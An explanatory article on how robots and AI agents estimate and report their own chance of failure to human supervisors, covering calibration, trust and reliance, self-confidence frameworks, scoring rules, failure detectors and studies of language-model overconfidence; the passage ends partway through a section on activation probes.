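# How Autonomous Systems Report Their Own Risk to Human Operators

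## What does it mean for a machine to report its own risk?

An autonomous system reports its own risk when it estimates how likely it is to fail or do harm and passes that estimate to the person supervising it. The system can be a robot, an autopilot, a driverless car or an AI agent that writes software. The person, whom engineers call the operator, can stop the system, correct it or take over. The report may be a percentage on a screen, a word such as "poor", a siren, or a question for the operator to answer.

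The robotics paper *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a team that sends a semi-autonomous robot into dangerous terrain to search for disaster survivors. A supervisor monitors the robot from a safe distance through a video feed and position data, and must repeatedly decide whether to let it drive itself or take the controls. A supervisor who overestimates the robot may push it into terrain it cannot handle, while one who underestimates it will spend the mission steering when the robot could have driven itself. An unexpected failure can also make the supervisor reluctant to rely on the robot later, even for tasks it does well.

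*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why watching a video of a machine is not enough to judge its competence. First, people are good at inferring from one performance what else another person can do, but this skill does not carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. Second, machines generally have no built-in way to work out or communicate the limits of their competence, so somebody has to design one. Israelsen and colleagues call the result "machine self-confidence", meaning statistics that the machine computes about its own knowledge, planning and likely results.

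### Supervising through a computer

The supervisor's job is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as the work of a person who sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer does the sensing and acting. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a manager gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. Its simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a late passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

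Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. Their description of a good system is still a fair specification for a risk report. The system would give its supervisor all the information a decision needs and no more, in the most understandable form, with alerts for conditions that require attention and some indication of each option's likely outcome.

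To monitor or intervene, the supervisor of the rescue robot can wait, question the robot, correct it (for example, by giving it a new route), take over the driving, or stop it. A question takes seconds, while stopping the robot may delay the search for someone under the rubble. A report is useful when it could change which of these actions the supervisor picks. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment* suggests that a report of "fair" confidence could prompt the supervisor to watch more closely without taking over. A report that the robot is doing better than expected could equally justify handing control back.

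### Risk is more than the chance of failure

Risk combines the probability of a bad outcome with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is expected loss. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and cost $c_i$, the expected loss is

$$R = \sum_i p_i c_i.$$

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. On the first, it has a 20% chance of getting stuck for 5 minutes. On the second, it has a 1% chance of falling through a floor, and fetching a replacement would take 100 minutes. The expected loss is one minute on either route. If the robot reports only its chance of getting through without trouble, the supervisor sees 80% for the first route and 99% for the second, so the second looks far safer. Reporting the expected loss may not be enough either, because a team with no replacement robot has good reason to give the fall more weight than the formula gives it.

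Stated confidence, the machine's figure for its chance of succeeding or being right, is only part of a risk estimate. A figure such as "85% confident" has no definite meaning unless it is clear what counts as success. In the rescue-robot paper, the supervisor can set a limit, such as reaching the goal within 60 seconds, and the robot's confidence refers only to that limit. A robot could be very likely to arrive on time and also quite likely to hit something on the way. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, defines a robot's proficiency in terms of its chance of accomplishing the task within some period, across a given set of environmental variations, and relative to the standards of the setting.

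### Readings, alerts and requests

A machine can communicate its risk as a continuous reading, an alert, or a request for a decision. A reading stays on the screen, like a fuel gauge, and informs the operator only when they look at it. The rescue robot's interface has a panel showing the robot's current confidence and a button for requesting a new assessment. An alert interrupts the operator when a risk estimate crosses a threshold. A request leaves a choice to the operator. Norton and colleagues describe a robot that fetches parts for a person building gearboxes and could ask for help if it fails to pick up a screw after a set number of attempts. AI agents make similar requests, called permission prompts, when they ask a user to approve an action before carrying it out.

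Readings, alerts and requests differ most clearly when nothing happens. An operator has to keep checking a reading, but can look elsewhere while relying on an alert. The operator then comes to treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, although a broken sensor or a badly chosen threshold can also cause silence. For a request, the designer has to decide in advance whether the machine waits, goes ahead or gives up if the operator doesn't respond. Alerts and requests also take up attention, and people who receive too many start to respond less, which is known as alarm fatigue.

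Norton and colleagues separate assessments made before, during and after a task, and these fit Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle well. A report before the task helps the operator plan, including deciding whether to give the robot the job at all. A report during the task supports monitoring and intervention, and one afterwards helps the operator and whoever maintains the robot learn from what happened. Estimates made beforehand go stale. If debris falls or a path closes, an estimate that was sound at the start no longer fits the building. The rescue-robot paper addresses this with an algorithm that recomputes the estimate when the robot's observations stop matching its predictions.

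### When an estimate is calibrated

Reports made after the task allow a check on the earlier ones. Collect all the runs for which the robot gave itself an 80% chance, and count how many succeeded. If the answer is about 80%, and the same holds at every other level, the estimates are calibrated. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, set out this definition in a review of how well people judge probabilities. In symbols, for every stated probability $p$,

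$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p.$$

An assessor is overconfident if only 70% of the events assigned an 80% probability happen, and underconfident if 95% do. A single outcome is very weak evidence of either. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that a statement given a probability of 0.7 can turn out false without discrediting the assessment, but that something is clearly wrong if an assessor gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true.

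Machine learning researchers adopted this definition unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), on fast decision-making models, calls a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, and uses calibration as the basis for deciding which cases to send to a human reviewer. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) warns that people who cannot tell when to trust a model and when to override it may defer to it too much and cede control.

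Calibration alone does not make a risk report useful. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard counterexample of a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. The forecaster is calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. The same is true of a robot that completes 80% of its runs and reports an 80% chance of success before each one. Its supervisor needs the figure to be higher before runs that will succeed than before runs that will fail. Lichtenstein and colleagues call this separate quality resolution, the ability to sort events into groups with different success rates.

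### Trust, reliance and the other calibration

A good estimate still has to affect what a person does, and researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. A person relies on a machine when they let it act or accept its output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, the effort of switching the automation on and the operator's confidence in their own skill all affect whether the operator relies on it. A supervisor who trusts a robot completely may still drive it the last three metres by hand because changing modes would take longer, and one who distrusts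 it may leave it running because two other robots need attention.

Lee and See say trust is based on performance, process and purpose. For the rescue robot, performance would be its record on rubble, process would be how it plans a path, and purpose would be whether its designers built it for disaster sites or warehouse floors. A risk figure alone relates mostly to performance. Lee and See also warn that making information available does not by itself produce appropriate trust, because people have to be able to take it in.

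Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for problems in how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course and run aground after its navigation system malfunctioned. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Over-trust, or trusting a machine more than its performance warrants, can lead to misuse, but an overworked operator can also rely on a machine too much without over-trusting it. Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which are common when designers ignore the base rate, meaning how often the danger occurs. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for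 the people left to supervise it.

Since both errors do damage, the goal is appropriate reliance rather than more trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, describes this as the objective of human-factors research generally. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, describe appropriate reliance as knowing when to accept an AI's recommendations and when to reject them. For a machine that acts, the definition should also compare the machine with the person, because low confidence is a reason to take over only when the person would do better. If a robot has a 60% chance of climbing a slope and its supervisor, steering over a delayed video link, has only a 40% chance, the supervisor should let the robot climb.

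Confusingly, the literature calls this matching of people to machines "calibration" as well. Lee and See use the word for the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for measuring trust while a system runs, turns the idea into a subtraction:

$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t,$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of the person's trust at time $t$ and $M_t$ an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. If the gap exceeds a chosen threshold the person over-trusts the machine, and if it falls below the negative of that threshold the person under-trusts it. The formula is tidy, but it needs a common scale for an attitude and a track record, and it is far from obvious what the unit would be.

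Both meanings of "calibration" can appear in a single paper. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) discusses both confidence values that fail to match true probabilities and "trust calibration", the adjustment of people's trust to a model's actual performance. Either property can be present without the other. A robot's estimates may match its success rates perfectly while its supervisor never looks at them. Or a robot may report 90% confidence when it succeeds 70% of the time, and a supervisor who has learned to read "90" as "70" may still rely on it as much as they should. Calling the first property "calibrated estimates" and the second "appropriate reliance" helps avoid confusing them.

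Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI's advice. A reported change in trust may therefore be a change in behaviour that has some other cause. Benk and Sokol also object that trust calibration presupposes a known right answer. In their example, a hiker follows a correct recommendation of the shortest path, finds no shelter on it when a storm breaks, slips and is injured. It is unclear whether the hiker's trust was well placed. This objection is stronger for open-ended decisions than for predicting whether a machine will fail at a defined task. For example, there is an answer to whether the robot reached the far wall in time, even if there may never be one to whether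 it should have searched there first.

### The chain from estimate to action

To report its own risk, a machine estimates that risk, selects what to include in the report, and chooses how and when to present it. The operator then has to notice the report, understand it and act on it. Norton and colleagues describe a similar process in four stages: the robot assesses itself, the robot communicates the result, the person interprets it, and the robot registers the person's response. Each stage affects the next, and the process can repeat. In their example of a robot fetching parts, the robot reports that it is unlikely to pick up a bin without dropping it. The person asks why its confidence is low, and the robot reports again in more detail.

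If any step fails, the report is useless, however well the others work. The rescue robot may miss a hole in the floor, which makes its estimate wrong. It may estimate the risk correctly but send only an overall score that leaves out the hole. The display may bury the warning in a corner, or the warning may arrive after the wheels are over the edge. The supervisor may be looking at another screen, or may take "bad confidence" to mean a weak radio signal. They may also understand the warning but have no way to stop the robot in time. If each of the seven steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would work together about 70% of the time ($0.95^7 \approx 0.70$).

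Acting on a robot's estimate of its own risk makes the estimate harder to check. When a supervisor takes over because the robot reported a 15% chance of success, nobody finds out whether the robot would have failed. The more readily operators take over when estimates are low, the fewer of those estimates anyone can check against the robot's own results.

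## How can a robot estimate its own chance of failure?

A robot that plans with a model of the world can estimate its chance of failure before it moves. It simulates the task many times and compares the results with what its supervisor would accept. The supervisor therefore gets an estimate even for tasks the robot never attempts.

Israelsen and colleagues base their account of machine self-confidence on this kind of robot. Their running example is a truck that delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A dispatcher who does not know how the software works has to approve or cancel each trip. The software treats the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. Its main parts are the possible states (where the truck and the gang are), the actions the truck can take, the probability that an action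 leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. In one version, the truck loses 100 points for every step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for arriving. A program called a solver uses these parts to work out a policy, a rule that gives the truck's action in each state.

The policy is designed to maximize average reward. Israelsen and colleagues object to reporting that average as the robot's confidence because it hides the spread of results. A truck that always scores zero has the same average as one that scores 1,000 half the time and loses 1,000 the other half. Reward points also mean little to a dispatcher, since engineers adjust them until the truck behaves sensibly.

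### Five factors

Israelsen and colleagues propose Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework that splits a robot's confidence into five factors. They developed and tested methods for two of these factors.

| Factor | What it assesses | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Whether the likely results of the task are acceptable | Implemented, with simulated tests |
| Solver quality | Whether the robot's policy is good enough for the task | Implemented, with simulated tests |
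| Model quality | Whether the robot's model matches what happens in reality | Partial: statistical tests exist for some models |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Whether the states, actions and rewards describe the task the user has in mind | Mostly open |
| Past experience | What earlier attempts at similar tasks, by this robot or others, imply for this one | Mostly open |

The implemented factors are the easier ones because they can be calculated by taking the robot's model as given. Assessing the others requires judging whether people built the right model. For alignment, Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for checking whether a model covers everything the user cares about. They also leave open how to combine the five values. The robot could report them side by side or report only the lowest.

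### From simulated runs to a confidence value

Outcome assessment starts with a choice by the evaluator, who picks a measure of the result, $z$, for which larger is better, and a minimum acceptable value, $z^*$. The robot then simulates the task repeatedly, drawing chance events at random from its model. This gives $N$ results, $z_1, \ldots, z_N$. Next, the robot compares how far and how often they fall on each side of the minimum:

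$$\text{UPM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(z_i - z^*,\, 0), \qquad \text{LPM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(z^* - z_i,\, 0).$$

The upper partial moment, UPM, is the average amount by which results exceed the minimum, with every run that falls short counting as zero. The lower partial moment, LPM, is the average shortfall, with every acceptable run counting as zero. The ratio UPM/LPM can be anything from zero to infinity, so a last step maps it to a value between −1 and 1:

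$$I_O = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-k \log(\text{UPM}/\text{LPM})}} - 1 = \frac{\text{UPM}^k - \text{LPM}^k}{\text{UPM}^k + \text{LPM}^k}.$$

The constant $k$ sets how steeply confidence changes when gains and shortfalls are nearly equal. At $k = 1$, the formula is the difference between the two moments divided by their sum.

Suppose a robot has to deliver a part within 60 seconds, and ten simulated deliveries take 40, 42, 45, 48, 50, 52, 55, 58, 65 and 85 seconds. Since shorter is better, let $z$ be the number of seconds to spare, with a minimum of zero. The eight punctual runs have 20, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 5 and 2 seconds to spare, or 90 in total. The two late runs miss the limit by 5 and 25 seconds, or 30 in total. Dividing by ten runs gives an upper moment of 9 and a lower moment of 3, so the ratio is 3 and

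$$I_O = \frac{9 - 3}{9 + 3} = 0.5.$$

The confidence value is not a probability. The robot was on time in 80% of the runs. If the slowest run had taken 145 seconds instead of 85, that percentage would not change, but the lower moment would rise to 9 and the confidence value would fall to zero. The value also depends on the time limit. With the original times and a limit of 50 seconds, the upper moment is 2.5, the lower moment is 6.5, and the value is −0.44.

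For tasks that either succeed or fail, Israelsen and colleagues describe a variant that ignores the size of each margin and divides the share of acceptable runs by the share of unacceptable ones. In the example, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, which maps to a score of 0.6. With $k = 1$, the score always equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance of success, so a supervisor can calculate the 80% chance of success from the score. Another variant handles several goals. The evaluator ranks combined outcomes, such as "caught", "late" and "on time", and the robot measures how many ranks each simulated run lies above or below the lowest acceptable one.

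Summarizing a distribution as one number loses information. A robot that is equally likely to be one second early or one second late gets a value of zero, and so does one that is equally likely to be ten minutes early or ten minutes late. Israelsen and colleagues also point out that a moderately positive value can come from likely small gains combined with a very unlikely large loss, which a supervisor would want to know about.

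Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate. If the true chance of success is 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Israelsen and colleagues ran between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations in their examples, and at 10,000 the standard error is 0.4 points.

### Hard task or bad plan?

A low outcome value can mean that the task is hard or that the robot has planned badly. In one simulation by Israelsen and colleagues, the solver stopped before it had found a good policy. Every simulated trip lost points and the outcome value was −1, although the truck did well on the same roads once the solver had finished.

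The solver-quality factor helps tell these cases apart. It compares the rewards the truck can expect from its own solver with those it could expect from a trusted solver that uses more time or computing power. Running the trusted solver on the truck would require those extra resources, so Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks on 341 randomly generated road networks to predict how well it would do. The factor ranges from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the two solvers are equally good. In a network of 13 intersections, solvers that searched 6 to 10 steps ahead performed about equally well. In a network of 45 intersections, solvers that searched 7 or 10 steps ahead did far worse than one that searched 25.

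If the outcome value is low but the solver value is high, the dispatcher should consider cancelling the trip. If both are low, it makes sense to give the truck more time to plan and ask again. In an experiment with human supervisors, the reports included both values.

### When the model is wrong

Simulation can only show what would happen if the model were correct. Suppose the delivery robot's model assumes a dry floor, but the floor is wet and every trip takes 50% longer. Nine of the ten deliveries above would then be late, yet the robot would still report 0.5. Running more simulations would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

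Israelsen and colleagues compare this problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice it. They acknowledge that evaluating a robot against an outside standard gives limited protection, because the data still come largely from the robot's own version of the task. The model-quality factor is the natural check because it compares the model's predictions with records of what happened, but a truck entering a new road network has no records there. Once moving, the truck can update its estimate as the rescue robot does, for example when the surprise index shows that its model fits poorly.

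### Checking the assumptions behind the design

A robot's designers usually know many of the conditions under which its software works, such as a sharp camera image, wheels that turn at the expected speed and furniture that stays where it is. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to turn these assumptions into a running estimate of the robot's chance of success. The designers write a small program, called an alignment checker, for each assumption they can test. They also add a few progress checkers, which measure quantities such as average speed and the proportion of the route covered, to catch problems that nobody thought of.

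The robot then uses its past runs to work out what the current readings imply. Its planner supplies the time the rest of the task should take if all goes well, $\bar C$. The robot looks for moments in past runs when the checkers gave similar readings, and finds how the time that remained compared with the planner's figure. If $t$ is the time already spent and $\eta$ is that ratio, the predicted total time is

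$$\hat T = t + \bar C\,\eta.$$

Suppose the robot has been driving for 20 seconds and the planned time for the rest of the task is 30 seconds. In the five most similar past cases, the rest of the task took 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 times as long as planned. The predicted totals are therefore 50, 53, 56, 65 and 80 seconds. Three of the five are within a 60-second limit, so if each case counts equally, the estimated chance of success is 60%. The actual method gives closer matches more weight.

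Cao and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots and a real one. The first simulated robot had to reach its charger in time while the experimenters blurred its camera image or interfered with its wheels. In each of four mazes, the rate of violated assumptions correlated strongly with the time the robot took (coefficients of 0.78 to 0.89). The real robot, an arm called Sawyer, had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. It learned from 30 runs and was tested on 30 new ones. In all three studies, the estimates separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allotted time. The alignment checkers usually did so earlier than the progress checkers, and reacted faster when the experimenters spoiled the camera image halfway through a run.

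Some estimates of success stayed too high. In one simulation, the experimenters damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the violations, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time because its past runs included no damage that severe. In another test, a person kept moving whichever block the Sawyer arm was reaching for. The checker for moving objects did not work properly, so the estimate based on assumptions alone stayed high. The estimates that used progress checkers dropped within 30 to 40 seconds because the arm was making no progress.

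Assumption tracking therefore depends on past runs instead of a model, and it works less well when current conditions resemble none of them. It also takes a lot of work. The charger-seeking robot needed about 1,100 lines of code to do its job and over 2,700 to assess itself. Using only its sensor checkers saved much of this work and still gave good estimates. However, a designer who builds a robot from other people's software may not know what assumptions that software relies on.

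### How to score an estimate

Several measures are in common use for checking such estimates against results, and they can disagree. Let $c_i$ be the stated confidence before run $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The Brier score is the average squared error over $N$ runs:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a robot's stated probability of failure and the outcome, counted as 1 for failure and 0 for success. Lower scores are better, and a robot that always reports 50% scores 0.25. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) notes that the expected score is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones, so a robot can't improve its average score by exaggerating or hedging.

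Expected calibration error measures only whether the figures match observed frequencies. The evaluator sorts the runs into groups $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps according to group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

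The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the usual measure of how well the estimates separate successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Take three robots that each make ten runs and succeed in five:

| Robot | Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
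|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% before every run | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% before each success, 40% before each failure | 0.085 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 90% before every run | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

Robot A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same figure for every run, so its reports don't help anyone decide which runs to stop. Robot B is poorly calibrated but far more useful. If the pattern holds over more runs, an engineer can also correct B's figures by replacing 90% with something close to 100% and 40% with something close to zero. This kind of correction can't help A, because any rule for converting its figures would still give all ten runs the same number.

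In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) applied Platt scaling to assumption tracking. Platt scaling fits a simple curve that maps raw confidence to observed success rates. On the charger task, it cut the calibration error from 9.2% to 0.7% but barely changed the AUC, a measure of how well confidence separates successes from failures, which went from 0.916 to 0.911.

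A second model therefore estimates whether the first model's prediction of success or failure is correct. It uses how closely the situation resembles past runs, how decisive the first prediction was, how much of the predicted total time has passed, and how much of the task is complete. On the charger task, the second model's calibration error was also 0.7%, and its AUC was 0.939. The differences were larger for the Sawyer arm, where the calibration error fell from 24.4% to 2.6% and the AUC rose from 0.774 to 0.948.

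The AUC figures are not quite comparable, because the first model's AUC measures how well it tells successful runs from failed ones, while the second's measures how well it tells correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Some of the benefit may also come from extra training data. When the researchers gave the first model this data on the charger task, its AUC reached 0.985, although its calibration error was still 3.9%. Extra data helped much less for the Sawyer arm. How best to combine the two models' results into one report is still an open question, but the arithmetic is simple in principle. A verdict of "failure" with a 90% chance of being correct implies a 10% chance of success.

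### Robots that learn from examples

Many newer robots have no model to simulate and no list of assumptions to check. Some run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom in the plate", into motor commands. Engineers train the model on demonstrations, and it can fail unexpectedly when the lighting or the objects change.

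Some of these networks choose each part of a movement from a fixed list of options and assign a probability to every option. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen options and test the result as an estimate of success. These probabilities are only indirectly related to success, since a robot can assign 99% to closing its gripper while it reaches for the wrong cup. Zollo and Zemel found that the raw estimates were miscalibrated, and that confidence was systematically too high or too low for some parts of a movement. Possible remedies are to apply a separate Platt correction to each part, or to rephrase the instruction several ways and average the resulting confidence. Rephrasing consistently reduced calibration error in their simulated tests. *VLAConf* (2026) scores how well the network's internal state matches successful demonstrations, instead of using movement probabilities,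 and then uses actual outcomes to convert the score into a probability.

Other researchers aim to warn of a failure during the run. *ActProbe* (2026) bases its warnings on how consistent successive plans are and how large the planned movements are. Collecting examples of failure can be dangerous for the robot and its surroundings, so *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses none and sets its warning level from a small number of successful runs. Successful runs can show how often a detector will raise false alarms, but not how many failures it will miss.

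In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to control both errors with a small network that reads the robot model's internal activity and produces a failure score at every step. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure began, reasoning that later images show a run that has already failed rather than one about to fail. The network also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp. Gemini, an AI model, labelled the time and type of each failure from video, so the results depend partly on the accuracy of its labels.

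To compare detectors, Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures each one caught before they began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging runs at random from the start would score 20% on this measure. In simulation, their detector scored about 68% on familiar tasks and 39% on tasks that required a new skill. On the new-skill tasks, the strongest earlier learned detector scored 30% and *ActProbe* scored about 14%. On a real robot, their detector scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, not much better than chance.

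The detector's guarantees weaken in the same way. The engineer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection, and Podolinsky and colleagues' method looks for an alarm threshold that meets both with at least 90% probability. This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every experiment in which the method found a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of those experiments, depending on the target, and the detection limit in 57–90%. A common alternative always supplied a threshold, but met its false-alarm limit on new tasks in at most 21% of experiments. For most targets, Podolinsky and colleagues' method found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, so engineers could see before deployment that the detector could not deliver the error rates they wanted.

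## Can an AI model's account of its own risk be believed?

An agent built on a language model, such as one that fixes bugs in a company's software, usually has no simulation of its task to run in advance. The model generates text, including commands for the agent to execute, but doesn't necessarily estimate the chance of failure in the process. To get an estimate, engineers can ask the model for one, run it several times to see whether its answers agree, train a small classifier on its internal activity, or have a second model judge the proposed action.

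### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model in the prompt for its chance of success, from 0 to 100. The model generates this number the same way it generates other text, so the number need not match its actual success rate. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that models could predict to some extent which questions they would answer correctly. More recent studies compare the stated numbers with results on harder tasks.

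*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions, from science trivia to logic puzzles. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had agents answer 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Before work began, a second copy of the model read the code and estimated the chance of success. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked a model to list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then let it try.

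| Model | Task | Stated confidence | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models from 2024–2025 | Six question sets | 88% | 79% | Michael and colleagues |
| Fable 5 | Document questions | 92% | 89% | Sánchez |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Document questions | 98% | 83% | Sánchez |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming tasks | 99% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |

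Overconfidence tends to be worst on hard tasks, where an operator most needs a warning. Michael and colleagues found that most models were underconfident on science trivia. On the hardest version of a task that involved predicting a person's age at death, they stated 34% confidence when their true chance of being right was about 10%. One explanation is that as tasks get harder, a model's confidence falls less than its accuracy.

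Some of these gaps are probably overstated. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". In the conjecture study, the model picked its own problems, and a model that picks the problems that look easiest will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated. Its estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures. It solved 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least 75%, and only 5 of the other 70.

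Subtracting a fixed amount won't correct every model's estimates. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on a programming benchmark by an average of 20 percentage points. Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points, although the researchers had also changed when they asked for the estimate. An operator who subtracted 20 points from every estimate would have made Opus 5's less accurate.

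Progress on a task does not reliably improve the estimate either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for a new estimate after every action on 500 programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite when a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 watched the first one work. The second copy's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, so the drop did not predict failure.

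Accurate confidence figures for single steps do not show how likely an agent is to complete a whole task, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time. It will get all ten right on 35% of tasks if the errors are independent, but on 90% if the errors all fall on the same tenth of tasks. An agent that reports 90% confidence at every step is calibrated in both cases. In the paper's tests on four models, stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome better than the number of steps taken so far.

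Training can make an agent's estimates of its own risk more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state its chance of finishing a text-based household task every time it acted. Part of the reward was 1 minus the squared error of that estimate (the Brier score is the average of these squared errors). An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 30%, but only 0.43 by stating 90%. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss in success rate. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so its estimates would help an operator more with assigning work than with deciding when to step in.

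### Checking whether repeated answers agree

Another approach ignores what the model says about itself. An engineer runs the same request several times, with some randomness, and measures how much the results vary. When the answers are free text, a program can first group those that mean the same thing. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the spread is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

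Five answers with the same meaning give zero, and a split of three to two gives 0.67.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required looking up several facts. The agents were right 82–87% of the time when the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% of the time when they followed four or more. A system that answered only when three runs agreed was right 87–88% of the time, but it left about 40% of the questions unanswered.

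A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, so the spread of its answers will be close to zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The spread of five answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.58, little better than guessing.

Finding a likely error also does not fix it. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, describes a test in which agreement separated right from wrong almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The system used disagreement as a signal to try again, and ended up with exactly the same results as a single attempt, at more than four times the number of model calls. Sethi gives a condition for when it pays to act on a warning:

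$$e\,r - (1 - e)\,h > c.$$

Here $e$ is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, $r$ is the chance that stepping in corrects a wrong answer, $h$ is the chance that it spoils a right one, and $c$ is the cost of stepping in as a fraction of the value of a right answer. If 80% of flagged answers are wrong, and another attempt by the agent corrects 10% of those but spoils 20% of the right ones, the gain is 0.04. If a person corrects 70% and spoils 5%, the gain is 0.55. A warning may therefore be worth sending to the operator even when it is of no use to the agent.

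Engineers can't have an agent repeat an action with real effects, such as sending a payment, ten times to see what happens. They have to compare repeated drafts of the action or run the whole task in a copy of the real system.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers known as activations. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the model's answer will be correct. Researchers run the model on tasks with known answers, save the activations $h$ from one layer, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

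$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. On a new task, the probe returns $p$ regardless of what the model says.

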